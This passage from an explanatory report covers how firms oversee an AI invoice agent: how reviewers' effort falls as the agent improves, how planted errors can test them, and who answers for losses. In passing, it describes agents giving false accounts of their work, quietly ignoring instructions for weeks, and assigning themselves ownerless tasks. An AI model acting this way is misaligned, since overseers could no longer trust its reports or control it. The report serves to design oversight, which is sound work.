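*e* = *Rp* (or 1, if *Rp* is larger than 1)

With a payment of *R* = 5 and an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer's effort is 0.5. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, effort falls to 0.05, and the firm has to raise the payment to 50 to bring it back to 0.5. At that payment, a reviewer who never opened a memo would still expect to collect 49.50, because the agent gets 99% of memos right unaided.

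The number of errors that get through does not fall steadily as the agent improves. With *R* fixed at 5 and 10,000 memos, the model gives:

| Agent's error rate | Wrong memos | Reviewer's effort | Wrong memos missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.25 | 375 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.05 | 95 |

When the agent's error rate halves from 20% to 10%, the number of missed errors rises from zero to 500. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. With an error rate of 1%, however, only 95 errors get through, even though the reviewer has almost stopped working and catches just five errors in 100. The firm's results are much better than they were at 10%, but the review contributes almost nothing to them, even if the firm reports to its auditors that a person checks every payment.

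Changing the payment scheme doesn't solve this if pay still depends on whether the final output is correct. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Under any other scheme that rewards correct output, the payment needed for a risk-neutral reviewer grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, which is slower but still has no upper limit. The proof covers bonuses for a high overall score, random spot checks and comparisons with colleagues' answers. So the manufacturer could not fix the problem by basing clerks' bonuses on its experts' monthly sample of ordinary memos, because a clerk who approved everything would score nearly 99%.

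*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose whether to do a task themselves, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Even though the workers in the model have no biases, they check less than their employer would like, because checking takes their own time and effort while most of the harm from an error falls on the employer. Finding a mistake also creates work, since somebody has to redo the task. In the model, a small change in a worker's ability or the AI's quality can make the worker switch abruptly between these options. If real workers behave like this, they might stop checking without a gradual decline that would warn the firm.

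### Planting errors in the queue

A *planted error* is a known mistake that a firm puts into a reviewer's queue to test whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security has done this for years with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Yin and colleagues propose using planted errors to pay reviewers as well as test them.

Suppose that 5% of memos contain a planted error and that the reviewer earns a bonus of 10 for each one corrected. The rest of the reviewer's pay is fixed. Spread over all memos, the expected gain is:

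0.05 × 10 × *e* − *e*²/2

The reviewer's best effort level is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The agent's own error rate *p* is not in the formula, so effort stays at 0.5 whether the agent is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. The reviewer cannot tell a planted error from a genuine one without checking, so must give every memo the same care.

Paying bonuses for correcting planted errors costs far less than paying for correct output. If each unit of payment were £1 and 500 of 10,000 memos contained planted errors, the reviewer would correct 250 of them and earn £2,500 in bonuses. An agent with a 1% error rate would get 95 of the other 9,500 memos wrong, and the reviewer would catch about 48 of those, so the bonuses would come to about £53 for each real error caught. Paying £50 for every correct memo would produce the same effort for about £497,500.

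Planted errors also show how well people review, which the firm needs to know even if it pays no bonus. Besides its experts' sample, the manufacturer can use them to find out why clerks' corrections fell by half between March and June. If the clerks caught 75% of planted errors in March and only 38% in June, corrections fell because the clerks were missing more errors. The firm can also use the catch rate to roughly estimate how many errors the agent made. If the clerks' 100 corrections in March were 75% of the total, about 133 memos were wrong.

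That estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the team plants only wrong totals, clerks will learn to check totals, and will score well while approving forged delivery notes. Yin and her co-authors suggest two sources of planted errors. The firm can alter the agent's output, which is easy to do in quantity, but the errors may look artificial. Or it can reuse the agent's real mistakes that somebody later corrected, though a new agent won't have many of those. The manufacturer could use both sources, and add new kinds of error as it discovers them.

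The firm also has to ensure that a planted error never causes a wrong payment. The payment system should recognise each planted error and block it after the clerk has decided, then send the original memo, if there is one, for review.

A catch rate for one clerk is much less precise than the rate for the department. If the department catches 75% of 500 planted errors in a month, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. If those errors are split evenly among ten clerks, the margin for each clerk is about 12 points. A clerk who scores 65% in one month may be no worse than a colleague who scores 80%, so the firm should wait several months before rewarding or disciplining anyone based on these rates. Mitchell and colleagues propose a gentler response to missed errors, such as a break, a change of task or more training.

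No one has shown that the bonus works on people in this setting. Yin and her co-authors only ran simulations with election survey and protein data, and they assumed the reviewers' costs and behaviour. Their method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% with the survey data and 70% with the protein data. These savings come partly from choosing more informative items to label, so a firm should not expect similar savings from its accounts department.

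### Salaried clerks with professional standards

In the model, the reviewer is paid by the item, knows the agent's exact error rate and cares only about money and effort. That reviewer differs from a clerk at a large manufacturer, who earns a salary, reports to a manager and has a sense of what the job involves.

A salaried clerk loses nothing at once by missing an error, but may be penalized later if somebody discovers it and traces it back. That possible penalty replaces *R* and can be far larger than any payment for a single memo, since a clerk could lose a job over one bad approval. But it matters only when the agent has made a mistake, so its effect on effort still shrinks as *p* falls. The effect is weaker still if the firm seldom finds missed errors or never works out who approved them.

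Professional standards make a bigger difference. Suppose the clerk takes some satisfaction in checking each memo properly, whether or not it turns out to be wrong. This adds *ve* to the clerk's expected gain, so the clerk chooses effort *Rp* + *v*. With *R* = 5 and *v* = 0.3, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.35 as the agent's error rate drops from 10% to 1%. Without *v*, effort at the 1% error rate would be only 0.05.

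A clerk who enjoys catching mistakes will find the work less rewarding as mistakes become rare, as will a clerk paid for accuracy. Only a standard for the checking itself keeps effort from falling below a minimum. Wharton states that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it bases this advice on an economic model, and the summary includes no measurements of how much such norms help. Managers in the Wiles experiment also had professional standards and missed most of the errors, though they were working under time pressure on an unfamiliar company's documents.

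The model therefore seems to predict the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Clerks have less reason to check a better agent, so a firm should expect them to take less care as the agent improves, but it can find out how much less only by measuring. A cash bonus might even do harm if clerks come to see careful checking as optional. The manufacturer could start by planting errors without offering a bonus, telling clerks about the planted errors, and privately showing them what they caught and missed. This would give them the prompt feedback that ordinary review lacks.

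### Other remedies and the evidence for them

Most of the other proposed measures come from research on attention and automation, and few have been tested with people who review agents at work. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20. Their main evidence for having reviewers record their own view first is a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance.

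| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's | Tested in experiments on AI-assisted decisions |
| Breaks | Studied in research on sustained attention |
| Rotation between tasks | Proposed for agents, partly from research on supervising unmanned vehicles |
| Separate roles for users and reviewers | Old practice in finance, proposed for agents |
| Monitoring review time | Proposed as a warning sign |
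| Monitoring whether reviewers look for evidence | New proposal |
| Planted errors as a test | In use and studied in baggage screening |
| Planted errors with a bonus | Proved in a model and simulated |

Having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's has the best support of the measures a firm could add to its approval screen. The clerk would read the purchase order, delivery record and invoice, enter the amount to pay, and only then see the agent's memo. This prevents the memo from anchoring the clerk's judgment and gives the firm an independent answer to compare with the agent's. It also uses up most of the time the agent saved, so the manufacturer could reserve it for invoices above £20,000 and a random selection of the rest. Clerks may resent it, since users in early research tended to dislike the designs that reduced overreliance. It also would not catch a forged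 delivery note, which would mislead the clerk as easily as it misled the agent.

Breaks and rotation reduce tiredness, cost little and are probably worth having, but a rested clerk still has little reason to search for an error that occurs once in 75 memos. Separating roles removes one reason to approve a bad payment, such as a buyer's wish to get the seals quickly, but it doesn't give the reviewer a reason to examine each payment carefully.

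Review times are easy to collect, and a six-second approval of £18,400 obviously deserves a question. Average times are less useful because they may fall when clerks become careless or when memos become clearer. Once clerks know they are being timed, they can also leave a memo open while they do something else. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that people will adjust their behaviour to suit such measures, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes. Checking whether the clerk opened the delivery note is more informative than timing the approval, although a clerk can open the note without reading it. The manufacturer already applies this test to its agent and could record it for clerks with the same software.

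Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. In the payment model, suppose that 500 of the 10,000 invoices are short deliveries, and that the agent gets 100 of those wrong and 33 of the other 9,500. A clerk who earns 5 for each correct memo and knows only the overall error rate of 1.33% chooses an effort of about 0.07 and catches nine of the 133 errors. A clerk who knows that the agent gets one in five short deliveries wrong will put full effort into those and almost none into the rest, and will catch about 100 errors. The finance team can already estimate the agent's error rate for each type of invoice from its expert samples, and can publish those rates for clerks to use.

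## What it means to be accountable for an agent's work

Reviewers will miss some errors however well a firm organises their work, and somebody then has to answer for the result. When the manufacturer discovers that it paid £1,840 for 40 pump seals that never arrived, its finance director asks who was responsible. That could mean any of five questions, and the answers differ:

| Question | Answer for the pump seals |
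|---|---|
| Who caused it? | The supplier that sent a false delivery note, the agent that relied on the note, and the clerk who signed off without opening the file |
| Whose task was it? | The clerk's, to release only payments that the papers support, and the owner's, to decide which papers the agent may rely on |
| Who must explain it? | The clerk and the owner to the finance director, and the firm to its auditors |
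| Whom do people blame? | Probably the clerk |
| Who pays? | The manufacturer, unless it recovers the money from the supplier |

*Responsibility* here means a task that someone has before anything goes wrong. *Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. *Blame* is a judgement that someone did wrong, and *liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalised for it.

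One person can have some of these without the others. The owner never heard about the invoice, but must still explain why the agent accepts delivery notes from a site where nobody checks the signatures. The production manager's "fine by me" reply had no effect, because the payment system ignores emails, but a colleague who reads the file later may well blame the manager. The manufacturer would lose money even if all its employees had done their jobs well.

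A contract can settle who pays for an agent's mistakes while leaving other questions of accountability open. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under such terms, the manufacturer would bear the loss even if the vendor's model had misread a clear delivery note.

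### Can the agent itself answer?

Collard (2026), in *AI acts like an employee*, quotes an IBM training manual from 1979: "A computer can never be held accountable." The manual concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. That goes too far, since a firm can let software reorder stock and have a manager answer for the orders. The more common version of the argument today concludes only that a person or firm must answer:

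1. To be accountable is to answer to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences.
2. An agent bears no consequences.
3. So an agent cannot be accountable for a payment.
4. Somebody must be accountable for it.
5. So a person or the firm must be.

An agent can do part of what accountability requires, because it will explain its work whenever someone asks. The explanation may be wrong, for instance if it cites a delivery note that the agent never opened. Clerks can also give false explanations, but a clerk who lies to an auditor risks their job. If "accountable" meant only "able to give an account", the agent could qualify, but the finance director would still need to check its account against the trace of its actions.

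The second premise depends on what consequences are for. The manufacturer can withdraw the agent or cut its authority, which protects the firm from further mistakes. But a penalty is also supposed to make people more careful beforehand and to compensate whoever lost out. Nothing in the invoice agent's design makes it read delivery notes more closely to avoid being withdrawn, and it has no money to repay the £1,840. Withdrawing it is closer to taking a faulty machine out of service than to disciplining an employee. This is true of present agents, but a future agent that responded to the prospect of a penalty would weaken the premise.

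Companies can be held accountable, so the second premise can't rest on the claim that only human beings can be. A company has no feelings and cannot go to prison, but courts can fine it because it owns assets, and auditors can question it because its directors and staff have to explain its conduct. An agent has neither assets nor staff of its own. The law could conceivably attach a fund to an agent to pay for some of its mistakes, but people at the deployer would still decide what the agent was allowed to do, and the fund might mainly serve to limit the deployer's losses. In 2024, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate entity.

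Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose sorting AI systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* This avoids the question of what an agent is. Their model is medieval English animal law, which distinguished dogs, whose owners could answer for them, from foxes and wolves, which had no owners. Nobody has to decide whether a dog understood what it did. Under this scheme, the manufacturer would answer for the invoice agent as an owner answers for a dog.

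The fourth premise, that somebody must be accountable, is true if "accountable" means having to explain what happened, but doubtful if it means deserving blame. An auditor can reasonably demand an explanation for any wrong payment, even one that nobody could have prevented, but it doesn't follow that somebody is to blame for it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. They usually can when the machine follows rules that its makers wrote, but a machine that learns can act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias called the result a *responsibility gap*, because the machine cannot be responsible and it would be unjust to hold people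 responsible. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

The invoice agent partly fits this description, because nobody at the manufacturer can say in advance which memos it will get wrong. But the finance team knows from its samples that about 133 in every 10,000 will be wrong, and it knows which types of invoice cause the most trouble. An owner who knows this and leaves the agent's authority unchanged has made a choice and can be criticised for it. Matthias's argument is stronger for a kind of failure that no test included, such as the first forged delivery note. Even then, people can ask whether the owner should have thought of forgery, which is a well-known type of fraud in accounts departments.

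Some cases have the opposite problem, where so many parties might be responsible that responsibility cannot be clearly assigned. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) calls this "responsibility abundance", a term from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, and discusses it alongside the responsibility gap.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to examine what each person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected always holding the person at the top responsible, because that person may have known nothing and controlled little.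 He also rejected holding the organisation as a whole responsible, because then no individual has to answer for anything.

In the pump seals case, this gives different results for people who handled the same file. The site supervisor reported the suspicious signature but could not stop the payment. The clerk could have stopped it but did not know about the signature. Not knowing is a poor excuse if the clerk had time to open the file, but a much better one if the firm allowed 54 seconds per invoice. Whoever designed an approval screen that didn't show the supervisor's comment also contributed, and is easy to overlook because they never handled this invoice.

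When a firm uses an agent, more people shape the result, including the vendor's developers and the people who wrote the agent's instructions. Employees also no longer make some of the decisions that others could later have examined. A manager can ask a clerk why they accepted a delivery note, but if an agent accepted it, the manager has to find out who, if anyone, decided that it should accept notes like that one.

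### Moral crumple zones

Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish pointed out that somebody usually is anyway. In a 2019 article she described the *moral crumple zone*, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators got much of the blame even though a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

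Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An accounts clerk is in this position if the firm requires a signature on every payment but provides no time to examine any of them. The clerk with 54 seconds can refuse a payment but doesn't have time to find out whether they should.

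A clerk who had ten minutes for the invoice and the delivery note on screen, but chose not to look, is not a crumple zone, however, and can fairly be criticized. The firm has to find out whether the clerk had a fair chance to check the invoice, and its records of workload and of which files the clerk opened will help more than the signature.

The agent's owner can end up in the same position. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog essay, argues that the usual advice to name one accountable person may move blame onto an employee who did not design the system, cannot fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. This is a stronger objection to naming owners without giving them authority than to naming owners at all, because without a named owner the blame would probably fall on whichever clerk signed.

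### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, both philosophers of technology, set out in 2018 what it would take for people to remain in control of an autonomous system and responsible for its actions. They had weapons and self-driving cars in mind, but their two conditions apply to office work too. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, restate them as follows:

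- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the reasons were different, the behaviour would be too.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

The manufacturer asks for a delivery note to avoid paying for goods that did not arrive. To test whether the agent checks that the note is credible evidence of delivery, the finance team can take an old invoice, change one fact, and see whether the recommendation changes. For example, they could date the note before the order or replace the signature with a former employee's. An agent that recommends payment whenever the file contains any delivery note will look reliable as long as suppliers are honest.

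Later work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguishes reasons by how close they are to the action. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to brake or change lanes and still ignore the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues call the immediate reasons proximal and the broader plans and values distal. The invoice agent might likewise match every quantity correctly but email a small supplier so many requests for documents that the supplier stops doing business with the firm, even though no single email would look wrong.

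Tracing fails when the named owner knows little about the agent. An executive who has never seen the agent's error rates, and doesn't know that it accepts notes from the second site, cannot explain the overpayment, even though the firm has named that executive as the owner. But one well-informed person is enough to meet the tracing condition, even if the clerks who sign the payments understand almost nothing about the agent. Baum and colleagues point out that the framework also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Here, the purchasing department wants the seals quickly, while the finance department wants proof that they arrived.

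### Answerable without being at fault

In a paper published in September 2026, Baum and colleagues start from a dilemma. Approving every step defeats the purpose of having an agent, but checks on overall patterns reveal some harm only after it has happened. Their running example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, who could not read them all and still save any time.

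They propose moving much of the supervision to before and after the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values, and conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over to a person. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards the person in charge inspects what it did and revises the agenda for next time.

Writing and maintaining the agenda is a duty that comes with the person's role. If something goes wrong, they owe an explanation whether or not they were at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The paper calls this obligation to give reasons to somebody in particular *strict moral answerability*.

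The idea answers much of Matthias's argument. He was right that it can be unfair to blame someone for behaviour they could not predict, but they can still have a duty to explain it. The invoice agent's owner can truthfully tell the finance director that nobody had seen a forged note from the second site before, describe the existing precautions, and say what will change. The owner has then answered for the payment, and the finance director may conclude that nobody deserves blame.

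The paper also lists four ways in which such an arrangement can fail: in specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Each points to a different place to look for the responsible party. At the manufacturer, the same overpayment might have happened because:

- the owner never specified that the second site's warehouse must record the goods
- the owner specified it, but the developers' instructions to the agent left it out
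- the instructions included it, but the agent did not follow them
- the agent had been ignoring the rule for weeks, and nobody read the traces that would have shown this

Only the third is a failure of the agent, and even there somebody chose to rely on an instruction rather than have the payment system enforce the rule.

Baum and colleagues consider two objections that any firm adopting the idea would face. The first is that luck affects who has to explain a loss. Two owners may take the same precautions, but only one has a supplier who turns out to be a fraudster. This is tolerable if the owner only has to explain the loss, but harder to defend if a bad year also keeps the owner from being promoted. The second objection is that a written agenda may create an illusion of control. Forty pages of rules can reassure a board even if the agent does not follow them, so the owner still needs evidence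 from tests and samples.

The account is philosophical, and the paper offers no evidence that colleagues will separate the duty to explain from blame. If they don't, strict answerability could turn the owner into the crumple zone Elish described.

### Whom managers hold responsible

In October 2026, researchers at the Wharton School and the market research firm GBK Collective published their fourth yearly survey, Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). They questioned 1,416 leaders and employees at large American organisations, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

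Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that more than 1,000 business leaders disagreed about who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent. About a quarter chose the employee using the agent, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% named the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

Some of this disagreement may come from the word "responsible". Entrepreneur's article switches between who is at fault, who is responsible and who should answer for the mistake. A respondent thinking about who typed the instruction could choose the user, while another thinking about who must explain the mistake to the board could choose the risk team, and the two might still agree about every actual case.

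One of the article's examples shows how several people can be accountable for the same failure. An employee at an unnamed large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours, according to an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. The employee made the mistake, but a manager presumably let the employee connect AI to customer email. Whoever was responsible for sending limits also has something to explain, since a limit of 100 messages an hour would have kept the number of messages below 600.

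Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoice-processing software, told ITPro that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An executive who approves an agent's role answers for the design of that role, and an employee who reviews one exception answers for the decision they could make. By this rule, the quarter of leaders who chose the user were mostly wrong, unless the user also designed the process, as the retailer's employee may have done.

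Jeremy Korst, who co-led the Wharton study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible for AI's work, they most often say they have never thought about it. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, relays his remark and reports that 48% of the managers surveyed have a person approve AI's work before it takes effect, 35% use AI only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or sample checks. In most of these workplaces, then, an employee is directly involved in the work when AI makes a mistake, whether or not anyone has decided what that employee is responsible for.

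Employees notice when their firm hasn't decided who answers for an agent's work. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the US and UK in 2025, and a third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. Asana's Mark Hoffman told Startups Magazine that people hesitate to hand over meaningful tasks when nobody is responsible for mistakes.

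### Experiments on blame in mixed teams

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments on how people divide responsibility for a particular mistake. Participants read about a two-member team that processes bank loans and has made a harmful error, with no indication of which member was at fault. Some participants read about a team of two people, and others read about a person and an AI that did the same work. Participants then rated responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being the human team member, and in others they judged someone else.

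| Study | Participants | Error | Whom they rated | Paired with a human | Paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsification and irresponsible lending | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2 | (same study) | Filing error | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 296 | Irresponsible lending | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
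| 4 | (same study) | Discrimination | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human, by 7 to 14 points. The difference was about as large when participants rated themselves, although people usually try to shift blame elsewhere. In the fourth study, participants rated themselves about nine points less responsible than others, but having an AI teammate raised their self-ratings by slightly more than nine points.

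The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as having little autonomy. It works within limits that others have set, so the human appears to be the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision. In the second study, perceived autonomy accounted for the effect, but a threat to people's sense of worth from working with AI and the belief that AI lacks a mind did not.

The first study is weak on its own. With 302 participants, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. That study also used a single question, while the other three averaged three ratings, which reduces noise. The fourth study repeated the discrimination scenario with the better measure and found a larger effect. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but four results in the same direction are unlikely to be an accident of how they analysed the data.

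A bigger limitation is that every scenario involved a bank loan, and no participant stood to lose a bonus or a job. A clerk facing a real disciplinary hearing might try much harder to blame the agent. The scenarios also left the cause unclear, whereas a firm with complete traces can often establish it.

In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers took less responsibility when they believed an "AI employee" had written a document. That seems to conflict with this result, but Wiles and colleagues compared two descriptions of an AI, while this study compared an AI with a person. Both results would make sense if people assign responsibility according to how independent the AI appears, since a job title makes it appear more independent. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

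The experiments suggest that colleagues will assume the manufacturer's clerk had a real chance to stop the payment. That judgement may be unfair if the clerk had only 54 seconds. The firm can reduce the risk of unfair blame by establishing what happened, and what the clerk could see, before anybody discusses fault.

### Do agents need new ways of managing?

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of AI experts from universities and companies whether holding agents accountable for their decisions and actions requires new management approaches. The Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed or strongly agreed, and 25% disagreed. The panellists were invited, so these percentages don't represent the views of managers in general.

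Those who agreed said existing methods assume workers who act at human speed and use human judgement. Jai Ganesh of Harman International argued that managers leave people's roles and limits partly unstated because they rely on workers' good sense, while an agent needs explicit rules and thresholds. Shelley McKinley of GitHub said today's workflows were not built for AI's speed and scale, and firms need new processes to trace decisions and intervene in them. Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere added that it becomes very hard to prove who or what caused a failure.

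Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, disagreed. He argued that managers already delegate to people whose thinking they cannot fully predict, and remain accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai pointed out that society already governs fast and opaque systems such as nuclear power and algorithmic trading. He argued that people often call for new frameworks to avoid naming one accountable person.

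Part of the disagreement is about the question's wording. Several panellists objected to the phrase "holding agentic AI accountable" because it suggests that the agent is the one that answers. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF said that software cannot be accountable, and that the people who make and deploy it are. Chow, on the other side, also noted that nobody can sue or imprison an AI. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the panel agreed with a different statement the organisers put to them in September 2026, that governance which treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. An expert could consistently agree with both statements by holding that people must answer for agents and that firms need new methods to make this work.

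Dias's comparison with human staff is the strongest argument on the minority side, but Baum and colleagues give a good reason to doubt it. Johann Laux, one of the paper's four authors, was among the panellists who agreed that new approaches are needed. Delegation between people depends on things nobody writes down. Employees absorb a firm's priorities from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask whether they see why something matters. An agent doesn't reliably learn this way. A new clerk who received an odd delivery note from the second site might ask a colleague whether that site was allowed to sign for goods. The agent will apply that rule reliably only if somebody has written it down and tested whether the agent follows it.

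## How firms decide who answers for an agent

Somebody at the manufacturer has to write down whether the second site may sign for goods, and somebody has to test whether the agent follows that rule. The two jobs take different knowledge, and anyone who did both would be checking their own work. The manufacturer therefore divides accountability for the agent into five parts:

- The *business owner*, or simply the owner, answers for the agent's purpose, limits and results. Here this is the head of accounts.
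- The *technical owner*, an engineering manager, answers for whether the agent still performs as well as it did in testing. That covers the model version, the instructions, the tools and the traces.
- *Reviewers* answer for the decisions they can really make. A clerk who signs off £18,400 with the papers on screen answers for that approval, but not for the policy of accepting delivery notes from the second site.
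- *Independent risk and audit staff* check the tests, the error samples and the owner's decisions. They report to someone other than the owner.
- *A person with the power to stop the agent* is available at any hour. The agent emails suppliers at night, when nobody is in accounts, so this is the duty manager in IT.

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at firms that are expanding their use of agents. One of several fears practitioners described was that agents would keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Ten interviews can show what such people worry about, but not how often the problem occurs.

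### A responsibility chart for the invoice agent

Project managers often record a division of work in a *RACI chart*, with tasks down the side and roles across the top. R marks the people *responsible*, who do the task. A marks the one person *accountable*, who answers for the result. C marks people to *consult* beforehand, and I marks people to *inform* afterwards. For the invoice agent, the chart might look like this:

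| Task | Owner | Technical owner | Clerk | Risk and audit | Duty manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the agent may do and which papers it may rely on | A, R | C | C | C | I |
| Change its model, instructions or tools | C | A, R | I | I | I |
| Sign off one payment | I | – | A, R | – | – |
| Check the tests and error samples | C | C | – | A, R | – |
| Stop the agent in an emergency | I | I | R | I | A, R |
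| Restart it after a stop | A | R | I | C | I |
| Explain a wrong payment to the finance director | A, R | C | C | C | – |

Each row has exactly one A, because two people who share a task can each assume that the other is dealing with it. The A for a decision on a particular invoice goes to the clerk, who has the authority to refuse it, because the owner isn't there when the decision is made. This is fair only if the clerk has the evidence and time needed for a meaningful sign-off.

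This chart would not have prevented the £1,840 loss. The site supervisor left a comment about the signature on the delivery note, but nobody read it because nobody was assigned to deal with reviewers' comments. The chart covers only the tasks people thought of when they drew it up, so the manufacturer should add a row whenever a failure reveals a missing one. The chart also puts risk and audit in one column, which hides a conflict of interest. Someone who advised on the agent's limits should not audit them a year later, so the firm needs at least two people in that column.

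A chart also can't give anyone power. If the finance director insists that the agent keep running until the end of the month, the owner is marked accountable (A) for restarting it but has no real say.

### Four rules for choosing who answers

When something goes wrong that the chart doesn't cover, people fall back on simpler rules. The person who answers for the problem may be the agent's user, that user's manager, the owner of the process, or whoever set the agent's permissions.

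Holding the user to account makes sense for an agent that one person built for their own work, because they chose to use it, saw what it produced and could have ignored it. Microsoft treats its employees' personal agents much like any other app an employee owns and deletes them when the employee leaves, according to its *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. But the invoice agent has no such user, since it starts when an invoice arrives. The person closest to being its user is the clerk who signs. A firm that always blames the clerk makes them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

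The user's manager decides how much work each person gets, trains them, and can take the agent away from someone who misuses it. Firms already handle employees' mistakes this way, so making the manager answerable requires no new procedures. This works badly when several departments share an agent. If purchasing also uses the invoice agent to check contracts, the managers in both departments answer for their own staff, but neither answers for the agent's error rate.

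Donna Wilczek's principle that accountability follows ownership of the process suits invoices. The process owner can see an invoice's whole route from arrival to payment and can change the rules along the way. That person answers for the result no matter how many clerks and agents take part. The principle is a poor fit for a company-wide search agent, which belongs to no single process, and for losses that arise where two processes meet.

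Whoever sets an agent's permissions decides how much damage it can do. At the retailer whose AI sent false messages to 18,000 customers, the person who connected it to customer email without a sending limit could have prevented most of the harm. But often nobody chooses the permissions deliberately. Elsayed and Jones report that agents usually run with the access rights of the employee who created them. One of their interviewees, who works in healthcare, explained that if a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, everyone who uses the agent can reach those records too. Holding whoever set the permissions responsible also doesn't help with mistakes that an agent makes within sensible permissions. For example, the invoice agent was wrong about a delivery note, but it has to read delivery notes to do its job.

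The process owner is the best default, because that person can change most of what leads to a loss. The other rules still matter for particular decisions. For instance, a manager should answer for a clerk's workload, and an administrator should answer for granting access that nobody requested.

### Four hard cases

Each rule picks out different people when the circumstances are awkward:

| Case | User | User's manager | Process owner | Permission setter |
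|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approved 400 items that day | The reviewer | Whoever set the workload | Head of accounts | Whoever let one person approve so many |
| The owner inherited the agent | The clerk who signed | The clerk's manager | The new owner | Possibly someone who has left |
| A vendor update changed its behaviour overnight | The clerk who signed | The clerk's manager | Head of accounts | Whoever let updates in untested |
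| Two departments' agents caused the loss together | Nobody used both | Two managers | Two owners | Two administrators |

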